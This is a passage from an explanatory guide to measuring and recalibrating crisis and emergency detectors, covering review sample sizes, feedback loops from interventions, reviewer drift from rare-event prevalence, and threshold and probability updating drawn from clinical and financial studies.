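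Newer methods let the model help choose which cases people review. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) selects cases in batches and updates its choices as labels arrive. Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Pro-Active Inference*, choose one case at a time from all unlabelled cases, favouring those the model is least sure about while giving every case some chance of selection. In their tests on eight datasets, simpler approaches, including plain random sampling, sometimes did better. Their first variance formula sometimes gave intervals that were too narrow when human labels were limited, so they added a correction.

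These methods can still help reviewers find people in danger. If reviewers read every low-scoring case that the model marked as an emergency, they would check about 10,000 cases and find 89 people the detector had missed. That may be worth doing even if the overall sensitivity remains uncertain.

### Sizing the review budget

The number of reviews should depend on the decision the owner needs to make. The table is based on five minutes per review, as in the earlier staffing example.

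| What the owner wants to establish | Cases to review | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value to within 5 points | 270 flagged | 23 |
| Whether to lower the threshold slightly | 500 just below it | 42 |
| Sensitivity of at least 50% | 7,500 unflagged, with no emergencies found | 625 |
| Sensitivity of at least 80% | 29,500 unflagged, with no emergencies found | 2,460 |
| Sensitivity of at least 90% | 65,000 unflagged, with no emergencies found | 5,420 |

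The last three rows come from turning the rule of three around:

reviews needed ≈ 3 × unflagged cases ÷ largest acceptable number of misses

With 400 emergencies caught, a sensitivity of 80 percent allows 100 misses, so the formula gives about 30,000 reviews. The table's figure is slightly lower because reviewers never check the same case twice.

Even a good detector can fail this test by chance. If it had missed only 20 emergencies, its sensitivity would be 95 percent, but reviewers would have only a 55 percent chance of finding none of them in a sample of 29,500 cases. An owner who expects reviewers to find a few misses needs a larger sample to establish the same minimum sensitivity.

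Webber found that giving 20 percent of reviews to flagged cases and 80 percent to unflagged ones produces close to the narrowest interval for sensitivity in a range of conditions, although it makes the estimate of positive predictive value less precise. To choose the total number of reviews, Tang and colleagues propose using the detector's probabilities to predict how many emergencies it missed. The owner then calculates the expected interval for several totals and picks the smallest total that is precise enough. This plan depends on the probabilities being accurate. If a detector gives the low-scoring group an average risk of 0.01 percent when the true risk is 0.03 percent, the owner will plan for 99 misses instead of 297.

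Their breast cancer data show how imprecise a small review can be even when the outcome is fairly common. Cancer had returned within three years in 4.3 percent of patients, and the algorithm's true sensitivity was 63 percent. When they repeatedly drew samples of 125 unflagged patients, 95 percent of the sensitivity estimates fell between about 45 and 87 percent.

### Separate error rates for groups and languages

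An overall figure can hide the fact that a detector works well in English and badly in another language. Suppose a language accounts for 2 percent of the cases in the main example and 20 of the flags. The original review would cover about 6 of those flags. If 2 of the 6 were real emergencies, the estimated positive predictive value would be 33 percent, with an interval of 10 to 70 percent.

Sensitivity would be even less certain. Reviewers would check only 20 unflagged cases in that language, and even if they found no emergencies, the detector could still have missed up to about 2,800. This limit is almost as high as the one for all languages together, because each reviewed case still represents 999 others. But the detector would have caught only about 8 emergencies, so its sensitivity could be from 0.3 to 100 percent.

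Estimating error rates as precisely for each group as for all groups combined requires many more reviews. With ten equally common languages, measuring positive predictive value to within 5 points for each language would take about 790 reviews of flagged cases, compared with 270 for all languages combined. Showing that sensitivity was at least 80 percent for each language would take about 259,000 reviews of unflagged cases, compared with 29,500.

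Comparisons between groups are less precise still, because they combine the errors of two estimates. If each language's positive predictive value is accurate to within 5 points, the difference between two languages is accurate only to within about 7. With ten separate 95 percent intervals, there is also a 40 percent chance that at least one doesn't contain the true value. An owner should therefore check a worrying result for one language with new reviews before acting on it.

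Reviewing more flagged cases can't show whether the detector misses more emergencies in one group than in another. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) explains that such differences can't be determined from selectively labelled data without further assumptions. If speakers of one language set off half as many alarms per person as other users, they may have fewer emergencies, or the detector may miss more of theirs.

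Planted cases are the cheapest way to look for a large gap in detection rates between languages. If native speakers write 200 realistic cases in each of two languages, and the detector flags 160 in one and 100 in the other, the difference is far too large to be chance. The detector's owner would have good reason to improve it in the second language, even without knowing how many real emergencies it had missed.

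## When reviewers and interventions change the labels

Wrong labels produce wrong error rates even when the review sample is well drawn, and reviewing more cases in the same way doesn't fix this. Staff may treat a patient in time to prevent an emergency and then record the alarm as false. A reviewer's standard may also change, so that in July she labels a message an emergency that she would have dismissed in January.

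### When a successful action looks like a false alarm

Suppose a hospital monitors 10,000 patients, 100 of whom would collapse without help. A detector flags 400 patients, including 80 of those 100, and staff respond to every flag. The table shows what the hospital would record if the response prevents none, half or 90 percent of those 80 collapses.

| | Prevents none | Prevents half | Prevents 90% |
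|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who collapse | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Unflagged patients who collapse | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Apparent sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Collapses prevented | 0 | 40 | 72 |

The detector is equally good in all three columns, but it appears to perform worst in the column where it helps patients most. If engineers retrained it on the records in the last column, it would estimate a 2 percent risk for patients like those it had flagged. A hospital that responds only to risks of 5 percent or more would stop responding to these patients, and would no longer prevent the 72 collapses.

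The 2 percent accurately estimates these patients' risk with intervention, but the expected-cost rule needs their risk if nobody acts, which is 20 percent. The hospital should therefore correct the estimate rather than lower the threshold to 2 percent, which would restore the alarms but also flag patients whose untreated risk really is 2 percent. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) gives the example of EuroSCORE2, a heart-risk score. A new version fitted to current patients would estimate their risk after doctors had seen the old score and perhaps acted on it.

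Researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where a model changes the outcomes it predicts. The term comes from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) uses the term "naive model replacement" for the usual practice of replacing a model with a new one fitted to the latest data.

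In the example, naive replacement would keep switching the alarms on and off. After a period without responses, the recorded risk would return to 20 percent, so the next model would raise alarms, and the one after that would not. Training on the whole history would help, but the estimate would stay around 5 percent, and the hospital would still stop responding in about one period in six.

### Simulations of retraining

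In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated this with intensive-care records. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict deaths in one period and applied it in the next. They then changed some of the correctly predicted deaths to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the warnings, and retrained the model. Each time, they set the threshold to catch 90 percent of deaths.

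When only 5 percent of the correct predictions led to a rescue, one round of retraining cut specificity from 44 to 27 percent and the area under the ROC curve from 0.82 to 0.74. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

Rescues may not explain the whole drop. The simulation also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly cleared died of neglect, which added wrong labels of the opposite kind. Average specificity over all the rounds was 60 percent when the model had no effect, 48 percent when 5 percent of correct predictions led to a rescue, and 41 percent when half of them did. If rescues were the only cause, ten times as many would probably have lowered specificity by more than another 7 points.

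One detector can also spoil the labels for another. In a second simulation, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed an acute kidney injury. Using a model that predicted kidney injuries prevented 185 of those deaths, and the specificity of a new model for predicting deaths fell from 63 to 54 percent. A chatbot company could have the same problem if it trains a suicide detector on conversations in which another system has already changed the replies.

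Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated the opposite feedback loop. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may give palliative care instead of treatment, and the patient dies. The records then show the false alarm as correct. The first model wrongly flagged 20 percent of survivors. When doctors always believed the model, that share kept growing over repeated updates, although the area under the curve hardly changed. Resetting the threshold after each update to bring the share back to 20 percent failed because the data used to reset it contained the wrong labels. The share grew much more slowly when doctors were sceptical of the predictions.

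Helping people can therefore lower a detector's accuracy, and a detector can stay accurate because it harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) makes this argument and notes that current guidelines for checking such models cover only discrimination and calibration. Owners should also track the total number of people who come to harm. In the table, that number falls from 100 to 28 while every measure of accuracy gets worse.

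The response to a crisis alarm can change the label used to judge it. An alarm may prompt a friend to call and prevent a suicide attempt, which makes the alarm look false. But if an alarm leads to an involuntary hospital stay and the detector's owner uses hospital stays as the label, the alarm counts as correct because it caused the stay.

### Recovering the missing outcomes

The most direct remedy is to withhold the action at random from some flagged cases and see what happens. This does more harm on average the further a case's risk is above the threshold. Using the harm values from the ovarian cancer example, where the threshold was 5.9 percent, withholding the action adds an average harm of 0.1 per case at a risk of 6 percent, 1.8 at 8 percent and 20.5 at 30 percent. Acting and not acting are almost equally good near the threshold, so an owner can learn about risk there with little expected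 harm.

The harm to individuals can still be serious. If a hospital withheld its response from 400 patients with an estimated risk of 6 percent and 24 of them collapsed, it would know that the true risk was between about 4 and 9 percent, but the response would have protected some of the 24.

Adam and colleagues argue that clinicians would not accept random decisions, because similar patients would get different predictions and staff would lose trust in the model. This seems too strong, because hospitals have already run randomised trials of alerts, including the CONCERN trial. But withholding an intervention at random is unethical when the danger is grave and the intervention probably works. No company should withhold crisis support from someone who has described a plan to die, or fail to act on a credible threat of murder, to improve its labels. Random withholding is easier to defend when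 experts disagree about whether the intervention helps, everyone still gets ordinary care, and an ethics board can stop the experiment.

Briefly delaying an intervention is a milder way to learn what happens without it. The defibrillator trials showed that many fast heart rhythms stop by themselves, which doctors could not have learned from devices that treated every rhythm immediately. But a delay shows only what happens before the system intervenes.

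Cases just below the threshold show what happens without intervention, unless staff intervene for other reasons. The system's owner can use these cases to check risk estimates near the threshold and cautiously extend the result to cases slightly above it. This needs no extra data, but it gives little information about cases with the highest scores.

Another remedy is to record who received the action, when, and whether the detector prompted it. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), which summarises the published version of the simulations by Vaid and colleagues, notes that most proposed remedies depend on this information. Even with it, Vaid and colleagues could not fully restore specificity, either by adding a marker for treated patients or by leaving those patients out. In the hospital example, leaving out the 400 flagged patients would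 remove 80 of the 100 people who most needed to be found. If staff treat every flagged patient, no statistical method can recover the risk those patients would have faced without treatment from the records alone, unless it makes further assumptions. If staff treat only some, they probably choose the sickest, so the flagged patients left untreated are likely to be at lower risk than those treated.

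The owner can also have reviewers label the person's state at the time of the alarm instead of the later outcome. They might judge whether a patient's breathing was failing at 10 a.m., or whether a message described a plan for suicide. A later rescue doesn't change that label. This is often the only practical choice for a chatbot company, which rarely learns what happened to a user. But the label then depends on the reviewer's judgement, which can shift.

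### Reviewers who widen the category

People often widen a category as examples of it become rare. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range stayed at 50 percent for one group, while for the other it began to fall after 200 dots and eventually reached 6 percent. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had rejected at the start, while the first group's judgements had not changed.

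The researchers then tried to prevent the shift. They told students that blue dots would become rarer, asked them to stay consistent, and offered $10 to the five most consistent. The money seems to have reduced the shift, but none of these measures eliminated it. When blue dots became more common instead, students narrowed what they counted as blue.

The same thing happened when 48 students judged whether faces were threatening, and when 84 acted as an ethics board and read 240 short research proposals. As the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4 percent, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. The proposal task is the closest to reviewing conversations, because both involve reading text and applying a standard. But the participants were students in a single session, and professionals with a detailed rulebook may shift their judgments less.

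### Reviewers who miss rare cases

In visual search, people tend to make the opposite error, missing more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment from 2005, in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. The gap was even larger in data from a game whose players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of the targets that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

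In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's screening queue over nine months. With these added, about 1 percent of the cases in the queue had cancer. The 14 radiologists who read them during their normal work missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12 percent. All six found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were visible. The false positive rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the session, a difference that could be due to chance.

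The two settings differed in more than how common cancer was, and the researchers acknowledge that an ideal comparison is impossible. They doubt that weaker motivation explains the difference, since the radiologists believed they were reading real patients' scans in the setting where they missed more cancers.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they said a target was present, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. In effect, each reviewer's personal threshold rises as targets become rarer. The size of the effect is uncertain, because smaller studies reported larger shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and the researchers could not get usable data for more than half of the eligible comparisons.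 Some misses may also be slips, because people who keep answering "no" can get into the habit of pressing that button too quickly (*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*).

Feedback seems to explain much of the difference between the two effects. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment online, cutting the share of blue dots from 50 to 10 percent, and analyzed results from 51 people. The same people narrowed the category when they were told after each dot whether they were right, and widened it when they weren't. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who did the version with feedback first didn't widen the category in the version without it.

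This explanation is incomplete. Caruso and colleagues note that in search tasks, removing feedback usually stops people from becoming stricter but doesn't make them more lenient. Evans's radiologists also missed more cancers in the clinic, even without immediate feedback on their misses. Reviewers of crisis conversations judge one case at a time and seldom learn the outcome, so widening seems the greater risk when they judge borderline messages. Reviewers who skim long conversations for a single worrying line may miss it. No study here tested either effect on crisis reviewers, so an owner has to measure which way their reviewers shift.

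Either shift can badly distort the estimates from the previous section. In that example, the detector caught 400 emergencies and reviewers found none in 1,000 random unflagged cases. If reviewers had widened the category and wrongly called one of those cases an emergency, that error would have added 999 missed emergencies to the estimate, and the estimated sensitivity would have been 29 percent. If they had instead overlooked 30 percent of real emergencies, finding none would be consistent with up to about 4,300 missed emergencies rather than 3,000, and the lowest plausible sensitivity would fall from 12 to 8.5 percent.

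### What agreement between reviewers measures

Expert reviewers also disagree with one another. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that clinicians agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time when they rated ChatGPT's replies in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. They judged whether each reply was desirable, not whether the user was in crisis, so the figure can't be used as an error rate for a crisis detector's labels. It does suggest that experts can differ a good deal in this area.

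Agreement also has to be compared with chance. If two clinicians each approve half of the replies at random, they will agree 50 percent of the time, so 71 to 77 percent is moderately better than chance. If each approves 80 percent at random, they will agree 68 percent of the time, so the same result is only slightly better than chance. When emergencies are rare, the raw figure is almost meaningless. Two reviewers who each mark a random 1 percent of cases as emergencies will agree on 98 percent of all cases, but almost never on which ones are emergencies. It is more useful to report what share of the cases marked as emergencies by at least one reviewer were marked by both.

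### Reviewers who follow the score

A reviewer who sees the detector's score may weigh it as evidence or simply accept it. *The message matters*, a study of computer-aided cancer detection, found that changing the wording of the computer's recommendations affected how well people detected cancer. Knowing the outcome can also influence reviewers. Evans and colleagues report that estimates of how many cancers radiologists missed on earlier scans range from 10 to 35 percent, and vary with whether the reviewer knew about the later diagnosis.

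When the detector's score influences how reviewers label cases, both positive predictive value and sensitivity look better than they are. If 120 of 300 flagged cases are real emergencies, but reviewers who see the flags also label 10 percent of the other 180 as emergencies, the positive predictive value appears to be 46 percent instead of 40. If the detector catches 400 emergencies and misses 400, but reviewers label half of the missed ones as non-emergencies because their scores are low, sensitivity appears to be 67 percent instead of 50.

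Blind review prevents this. The owner hides the score, the action taken and the outcome from reviewers, and mixes flagged and unflagged cases in random order. Mixing also means reviewers see emergencies more often. In the earlier sample of 300 flagged and 1,000 unflagged cases, about 9 percent of the mixed queue would be emergencies, compared with almost none of the unflagged cases alone. But people who respond to live alarms may need the score to decide which case to open first, so the owner needs a separate blind review afterwards by people who didn't handle the case.

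### Detecting and limiting shifts in judgement

The owner can check whether reviewers' standards have moved by having them rate the same set of anchor cases every few months. Since the cases don't change, a lasting change in the ratings must come from the reviewers or their instructions. Levari and colleagues used a similar set to measure agreement among raters when they prepared the research proposals for their study. All the raters judged the same 15 proposals, and each remaining proposal went to only some of the raters.

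Suppose reviewers rate 100 borderline anchor cases in January and again in July. If 16 change from "no emergency" to "emergency" and only 4 change the other way, the chance of a split that uneven is about 1 percent if the reviewers' standards haven't shifted. The owner should then retrain the reviewers and have them re-rate recent cases before changing the detector or its threshold. At five minutes a case, each round takes a reviewer a little over eight hours. Reviewers may remember the cases, so it helps to mix them unannounced into ordinary work and keep some in reserve.

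Anchor cases show whether standards have changed. To test whether reviewers notice emergencies at all, the owner can also hide known emergencies, called seeded positives, in the review queue. Evans and colleagues suggest using their method for routine quality checks. Their system revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report. A crisis service would need a similar safeguard to prevent seeded cases from triggering an ambulance dispatch, and it must leave these cases out of its error estimates.

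Seeding may also improve detection. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. Those who also saw 50 extra displays with a T, each followed by feedback, missed fewer of the original Ts and raised hardly any more false alarms. But the benefit depended on how closely the extra targets resembled the real ones, so seeding explicit suicide messages might not help reviewers notice indirect ones. The extra displays also raised the share with a target from 10 to 25 percent. An owner would have to add about 111 seeded emergencies to 1,000 unflagged conversations with almost no real ones to reach even 10 percent.

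*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier study that tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan, so test cases are better for measuring misses than for preventing them.

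Double rating, in which two people judge each case separately, shows where the standard is unclear, but Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether it reduces misses of rare targets. If two readers with the error rates from Evans's clinic made independent mistakes, and a mark from either one counted, misses would fall from 30 to 9 percent but false positives would rise from 20 to 36 percent. A third reviewer can settle disagreements. Because double rating doubles the hours, an owner might reserve it for borderline cases and for unflagged cases that someone marks as emergencies, each of which can greatly change the estimated sensitivity. A random share of the remaining cases also needs a second reading, or the owner won't know what the first reviewer overlooked.

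Reviewers also need a written definition with examples of cases just inside and just outside it. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because its guides for classifying conversations keep changing. Owners can limit this problem by numbering each version of the definition and storing that number with every label. When the definition changes, reviewers should rate the same sample under both versions. If they find 40 emergencies in 300 cases under the old wording and 55 under the new one, the owner can estimate how much of the next rise in emergencies is due to the wording.

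## Recalibrating on little data without drift

Even with reliable labels, a detector's owner who sees more false alarms or more missed emergencies has to find out what changed before adjusting anything, because each possible change needs a different correction. The harms of the two errors may have changed, the same score may now correspond to a different risk, or the detector may have become worse at telling emergencies from other cases.

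| What changed | Hospital example | What to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| The harm from an error | The response team loses staff, so each needless call delays help for more patients | The probability threshold |
| The risk that goes with each score | An influenza outbreak doubles the odds of collapse at every score | The translation of scores into probabilities |
| The ability to tell cases apart | New monitors measure breathing badly | The detector itself |

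Suppose the hospital's threshold is 5.9 percent. If the staff shortage doubles the net harm of a needless call, the threshold should rise to 11.1 percent, as it did when needless operations delayed other patients. If the outbreak doubles the odds of collapse, the threshold should stay at 5.9 percent and the hospital should double its estimated odds. It will then call the team for patients whose uncorrected risk estimate is only 3 percent. If the new monitors caused the loss of accuracy, neither change will restore it. Lowering the threshold would find some of the missed patients, but with more false alarms per patient found than before.

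### Fixed and re-optimised thresholds

Many owners do none of these things and instead search their past data for the threshold that would have worked best. This is common in economists' early-warning models for financial crises. Each time new data arrive, they refit the model and choose the threshold that would have caused the least loss so far. Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2021), in *Optimizing policymakers' loss functions in crisis prediction*, argue that choosing the threshold this way mostly fits noise, and that policymakers should fix it beforehand, based only on the harms of false alarms and missed crises.

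An earlier version, Sarlin and von Schweinitz (2017), proves that the fixed threshold given by the cost rule is the best one in the long run. If a missed crisis is four times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 20 percent. Raising it very slightly affects only the cases whose probability is almost exactly 20 percent. Those cases include four false alarms for each real crisis, so missing the crises does as much harm as avoiding the false alarms prevents, however many such cases there are. Past data therefore cannot improve the threshold if the probabilities are right.

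Sarlin and von Schweinitz simulated the effect of choosing a threshold by searching the data. They generated crises at random, so none of the model's inputs could predict them. The threshold that looked best was 43 percent in a sample of 100 observations, 47 percent in a sample of 1,000 and 50 percent in a sample of 10,000. The model also appeared most useful in the smallest sample.

They then simulated crises that one of three inputs could predict, with samples of 100 to 10,000 observations. They fitted the model on half of each sample and tested it on the other half. As the samples grew, the re-optimised threshold approached the fixed one, but it still varied considerably even with 10,000 observations. Fixed thresholds performed better on the test data on average, but in only slightly more than half of the runs, and the difference was usually not statistically significant. The researchers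 explain that chance moves the re-optimised threshold in a helpful direction about half the time, but the resulting gain is smaller than the loss when it moves in a harmful direction.

The first of the two real datasets covers financial crises in 28 countries from 1990 to 2010, with 1,729 quarterly observations and 14 economic indicators. The model is meant to identify the six quarters before a crisis. The researchers fitted it to data up to early 2005 and then updated it every quarter until mid-2009. When they treated a missed crisis as four times as bad as a false alarm, the re-optimised threshold moved between about 13 and 28 percent. This is equivalent to policymakers accepting 6.7 false alarms for each crisis caught at one time and 2.6 at another, although their preferences had not changed. The threshold's movements were not systematically related to how common crises were.

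The table converts the errors in the test results into an equivalent number of false alarms. The weighted model, which the researchers also proposed, counts crises more heavily during fitting and then always uses a threshold of 50 percent.

| False alarms as bad as one miss | Fixed threshold | Cost if re-optimised | Cost if fixed | Cost if weighted | Estimated chance that fixed does better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
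| 0.25 | 80% | 60 | 58 | 60 | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 184 | 190 | 190 | 47% |
| 4 | 20% | 372 | 334 | 332 | 71% |
| 19 | 5% | 338 | 395 | 388 | 59% |

The last column comes from repeatedly resampling the earlier data, so it can differ from the result of the single test. In the bottom row, the fixed threshold looks much worse because it missed 12 pre-crisis quarters instead of 9, with the same number of false alarms. In the third row, which the researchers consider the most realistic, the fixed threshold does better. In Hong Kong, the re-optimised threshold would have given a warning half a year before the crisis, and the fixed one a year and a half before.

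The second dataset covers currency crises in 23 emerging economies from 1986 to 1996, with 2,916 monthly observations. Crises were spread more evenly over time than in the first dataset, and the re-optimised threshold moved less. It also did better than the fixed one over a wider range of preferences. The 2017 version claimed that the researchers' alternatives improve performance on new data, while the published version claims only "similar or better" performance. The strongest reason to fix the threshold is therefore stability, since any new warning must then come from a rise in the estimated danger.

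The weighted model is also stable, but its output is no longer a probability, and the owner has to refit it whenever the harm assigned to false alarms or missed emergencies changes. It therefore combines the estimate of risk with the threshold for acting on it, which the owner should keep separate.

### Why a fixed threshold needs calibrated probabilities

All three methods did badly in the first dataset. If a miss counts as much as four false alarms, warning every country in every quarter would have produced a total loss equal to only 187 false alarms, about half that of any of the three. A threshold of 20 percent is right only if crises follow about 20 percent of the observations given that probability. Of the 351 observations in the test, 47 percent came shortly before a crisis, compared with 19 percent of the earlier data. Because the model was trained on calmer years, its probabilities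 were probably far too low for the run-up to the 2008 crisis.

Sarlin and von Schweinitz acknowledge that a fixed threshold depends more on correct estimates than the other methods do, and that clusters of crises can bias those estimates. An owner who fixes the threshold therefore has to keep the probabilities accurate, which is difficult when outcomes arrive late. In Sarlin and von Schweinitz's data, nobody could know whether a quarter was pre-crisis until six quarters later.

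### Updating the probabilities, from one number to a new model

The smallest update multiplies the odds of every case by the same factor. Statisticians call it an intercept update, and it suits a change in the base rate. The next smallest also changes the slope, which controls how far apart the high and low risks are. Both fit into one formula:

corrected odds = δ × (stated odds)^γ

If γ is 1, only the overall level changes, while a γ below 1 moves extreme probabilities towards the middle. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to a neural network that distinguishes pictures of vehicles from pictures of animals. The best values were 0.89 for δ and 0.17 for γ, which reduced a predicted 99 percent chance that a picture showed a vehicle to 66 percent.

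Larger updates fit a flexible curve relating score to risk, re-estimate the weight of every input, or rebuild the detector with new inputs. They can correct more kinds of error but require estimating more numbers from the same data.

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested ways to update a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They built it on 2,853 American patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8 percent died. Among patients from 2010 to 2015, 13.2 percent died. They updated the model every quarter, using about 456 patients and 60 deaths each time, and tested each update on the next quarter's patients.

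| Update every quarter | Numbers re-estimated | Area under the curve | Calibration slope (ideal is 1) | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.603 | 0.79 | 0.118 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.605 | 0.76 | 0.113 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.601 | 0.77 | 0.113 |
| Whichever update a test selects | 0 to 15 | 0.575 | 0.12 | 0.116 |
| All weights | 15 | 0.570 | 0.02 | 0.118 |

Refitting the whole model on 60 deaths produced predicted differences between patients that were almost meaningless in the next quarter. Changing a single number gave most of the available benefit. With two years of data for each update, or roughly 480 deaths, the full refit performed nearly as well as the simpler methods but never better.

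The original model performed slightly worse than giving every patient the average risk of 13.2 percent, which would have produced an average squared error of about 0.115. Recalibration corrected the level of the model's predictions but could not make it much better at distinguishing higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones.

### How much data recalibration needs

Even an update that adjusts only two numbers, the intercept and slope, can do harm when data are scarce. Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, simulated patients with known true risks to measure each prediction's error directly. In one example, where 10 percent of patients had the event, a model trained on 500 patients had an average calibration error of 1.5 percentage points. After this kind of update, based on 100 new patients, the error rose to 3.5 points.

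Updating a model on 500 patients usually changed its error little or reduced it slightly. It helped a lot only when the original model was poor, such as one trained on 200 patients with an event rate of 3 percent. It usually made a model worse if that model had been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population. Flexible curves did worst with both 100 and 500 patients.

Recalibrating helped much more when the population had changed. In real data on stroke patients, the rate of death or dependency was 80 percent in one group and 55 percent in the other. Recalibrating on 500 local patients cut the average error from 20–22 points to about 1.4–2.3 points. In sepsis data, where the event rate rose from 4.9 to 19 percent, the error fell from 12–14 points to about 2.5–3.3. Ebrahim recommends recalibrating on at least 500 local patients when the population differs or the original sample was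 small, but not when a large original sample came from the same population.

When emergencies are rare, the number of emergencies matters more for recalibration than the number of cases. At an event rate of 10 percent, 500 patients include about 50 events. In the band just below the threshold discussed earlier, 2 percent of conversations were emergencies, so an owner would have to review 2,500 cases to find 50, which would take about 208 hours at five minutes each. With 10 emergencies, the 95 percent confidence interval for an intercept update runs from about half to nearly twice the estimated factor.

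### Shrinking the update towards the current model

An owner with few emergencies can make a partial correction. Bayesian methods do this by treating the current model as evidence and combining it with the new data. Suppose the owner trusts the current estimates as much as data containing 20 emergencies. For rare events, the factor for the odds is approximately:

factor = (20 + emergencies found) ÷ (20 + emergencies expected)

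If reviewers find 14 emergencies where the model expected 10, the correction factor is (14 + 20) ÷ (10 + 20), or 1.13, rather than the 1.4 from the new data alone. If they find 140 where the model expected 100, it is 1.33. The correction grows as evidence accumulates, so nobody has to decide when there is enough.

Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) developed a method of this kind in *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*. Updating a model too quickly can make its predictions worse than leaving it alone, while updating too slowly leaves them worse than the best corrections in hindsight. The method balances these risks through the initial level of trust placed in the current model. In most of their tests, the researchers set this level so that updating could increase the model's average loss by no more than 5 percent.

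One test of Bayesian recalibration used 108,002 hospital admissions in San Francisco between 2012 and 2020 and a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic lung disease. Diagnoses became less common over the period, so the original model increasingly overestimated risk. Recalibration reduced an index of calibration error from 1.53 to 0.69, and a version that assumes the needed correction changes over time reduced it to 0.45. The area under the curve rose only from 0.904 to 0.906 or 0.907, as one would expect when the only change is in how scores are converted into probabilities.

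The guarantee applies to the average over the whole period, so the updated model can do worse than the original for a while, especially at the start. The guarantee also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If successful responses make real emergencies look like false alarms, the method will steadily learn to underestimate the risk.

### Tests that choose the update

Owners can also use statistical tests to decide how much to update the model. The usual method, called closed testing, starts by comparing the original model with a complete refit, according to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*. If the refit isn't significantly better, the owner keeps the original. If it is, further tests check whether a smaller update would do almost as well.

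This is sensible in principle, but the lung transplant model was still refit on small samples. Over 24 quarters, the tests triggered 12 updates, including 5 complete refits based on about 60 deaths each. With data from longer periods, the tests triggered fewer updates and the results improved.

Another method divides a model's errors into four parts to try to identify what is wrong (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026, *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough*). The predicted risks may be too high or too low overall, they may be too extreme or too moderate, the relation between score and risk may be curved, or patients with the same score may have different risks. Recalibration can repair the first three. The fourth requires a revised model, because any recalibration gives patients with the same score the same probability.

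In simulations with 1,000 patients, the tests led to the right update in 92 percent of samples when only the overall risk was wrong. They were less reliable when risks were too extreme, and they wrongly indicated differences between patients with the same score in 14 percent of samples.

An owner should test a model again after updating it, because correcting one error can reveal another. Ebrahim and colleagues built models on intensive-care patients with acute illnesses and applied them to patients with chronic ones. The simpler model predicted that 40 percent would die in hospital, but only 10.4 percent did. Tests on half of the chronic patients showed that its overall predicted risk was wrong. The researchers corrected this and tested the model on the other half. A plot of predicted against observed risk now looked almost perfect, but the tests still showed differences between patients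 with the same score, which the first error had hidden.

They also give a formula for the number of cases needed to detect an error in the overall risk. For rare events, it implies that an owner needs about 31 expected emergencies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 50 percent rise, and about 196 to detect a 20 percent rise. Many crisis services will see fewer than that in a year, so a test that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

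### Chance and repeated looks

Suppose a well-calibrated model predicts an average of 10 emergencies a month among the cases below the threshold. If emergencies are independent, chance alone will produce 14 or more in about 14 percent of months, and 20 or more in about 0.35 percent. A month with 14 is no reason to change anything, but a month with 20 warrants investigation.

Monthly checks increase the risk of adjusting the system in response to chance variation. If the owner adjusts it whenever the monthly count reaches 14, there is an 83 percent chance of at least one adjustment a year even if nothing has changed. If the limit is 20, the chance is about 4 percent.

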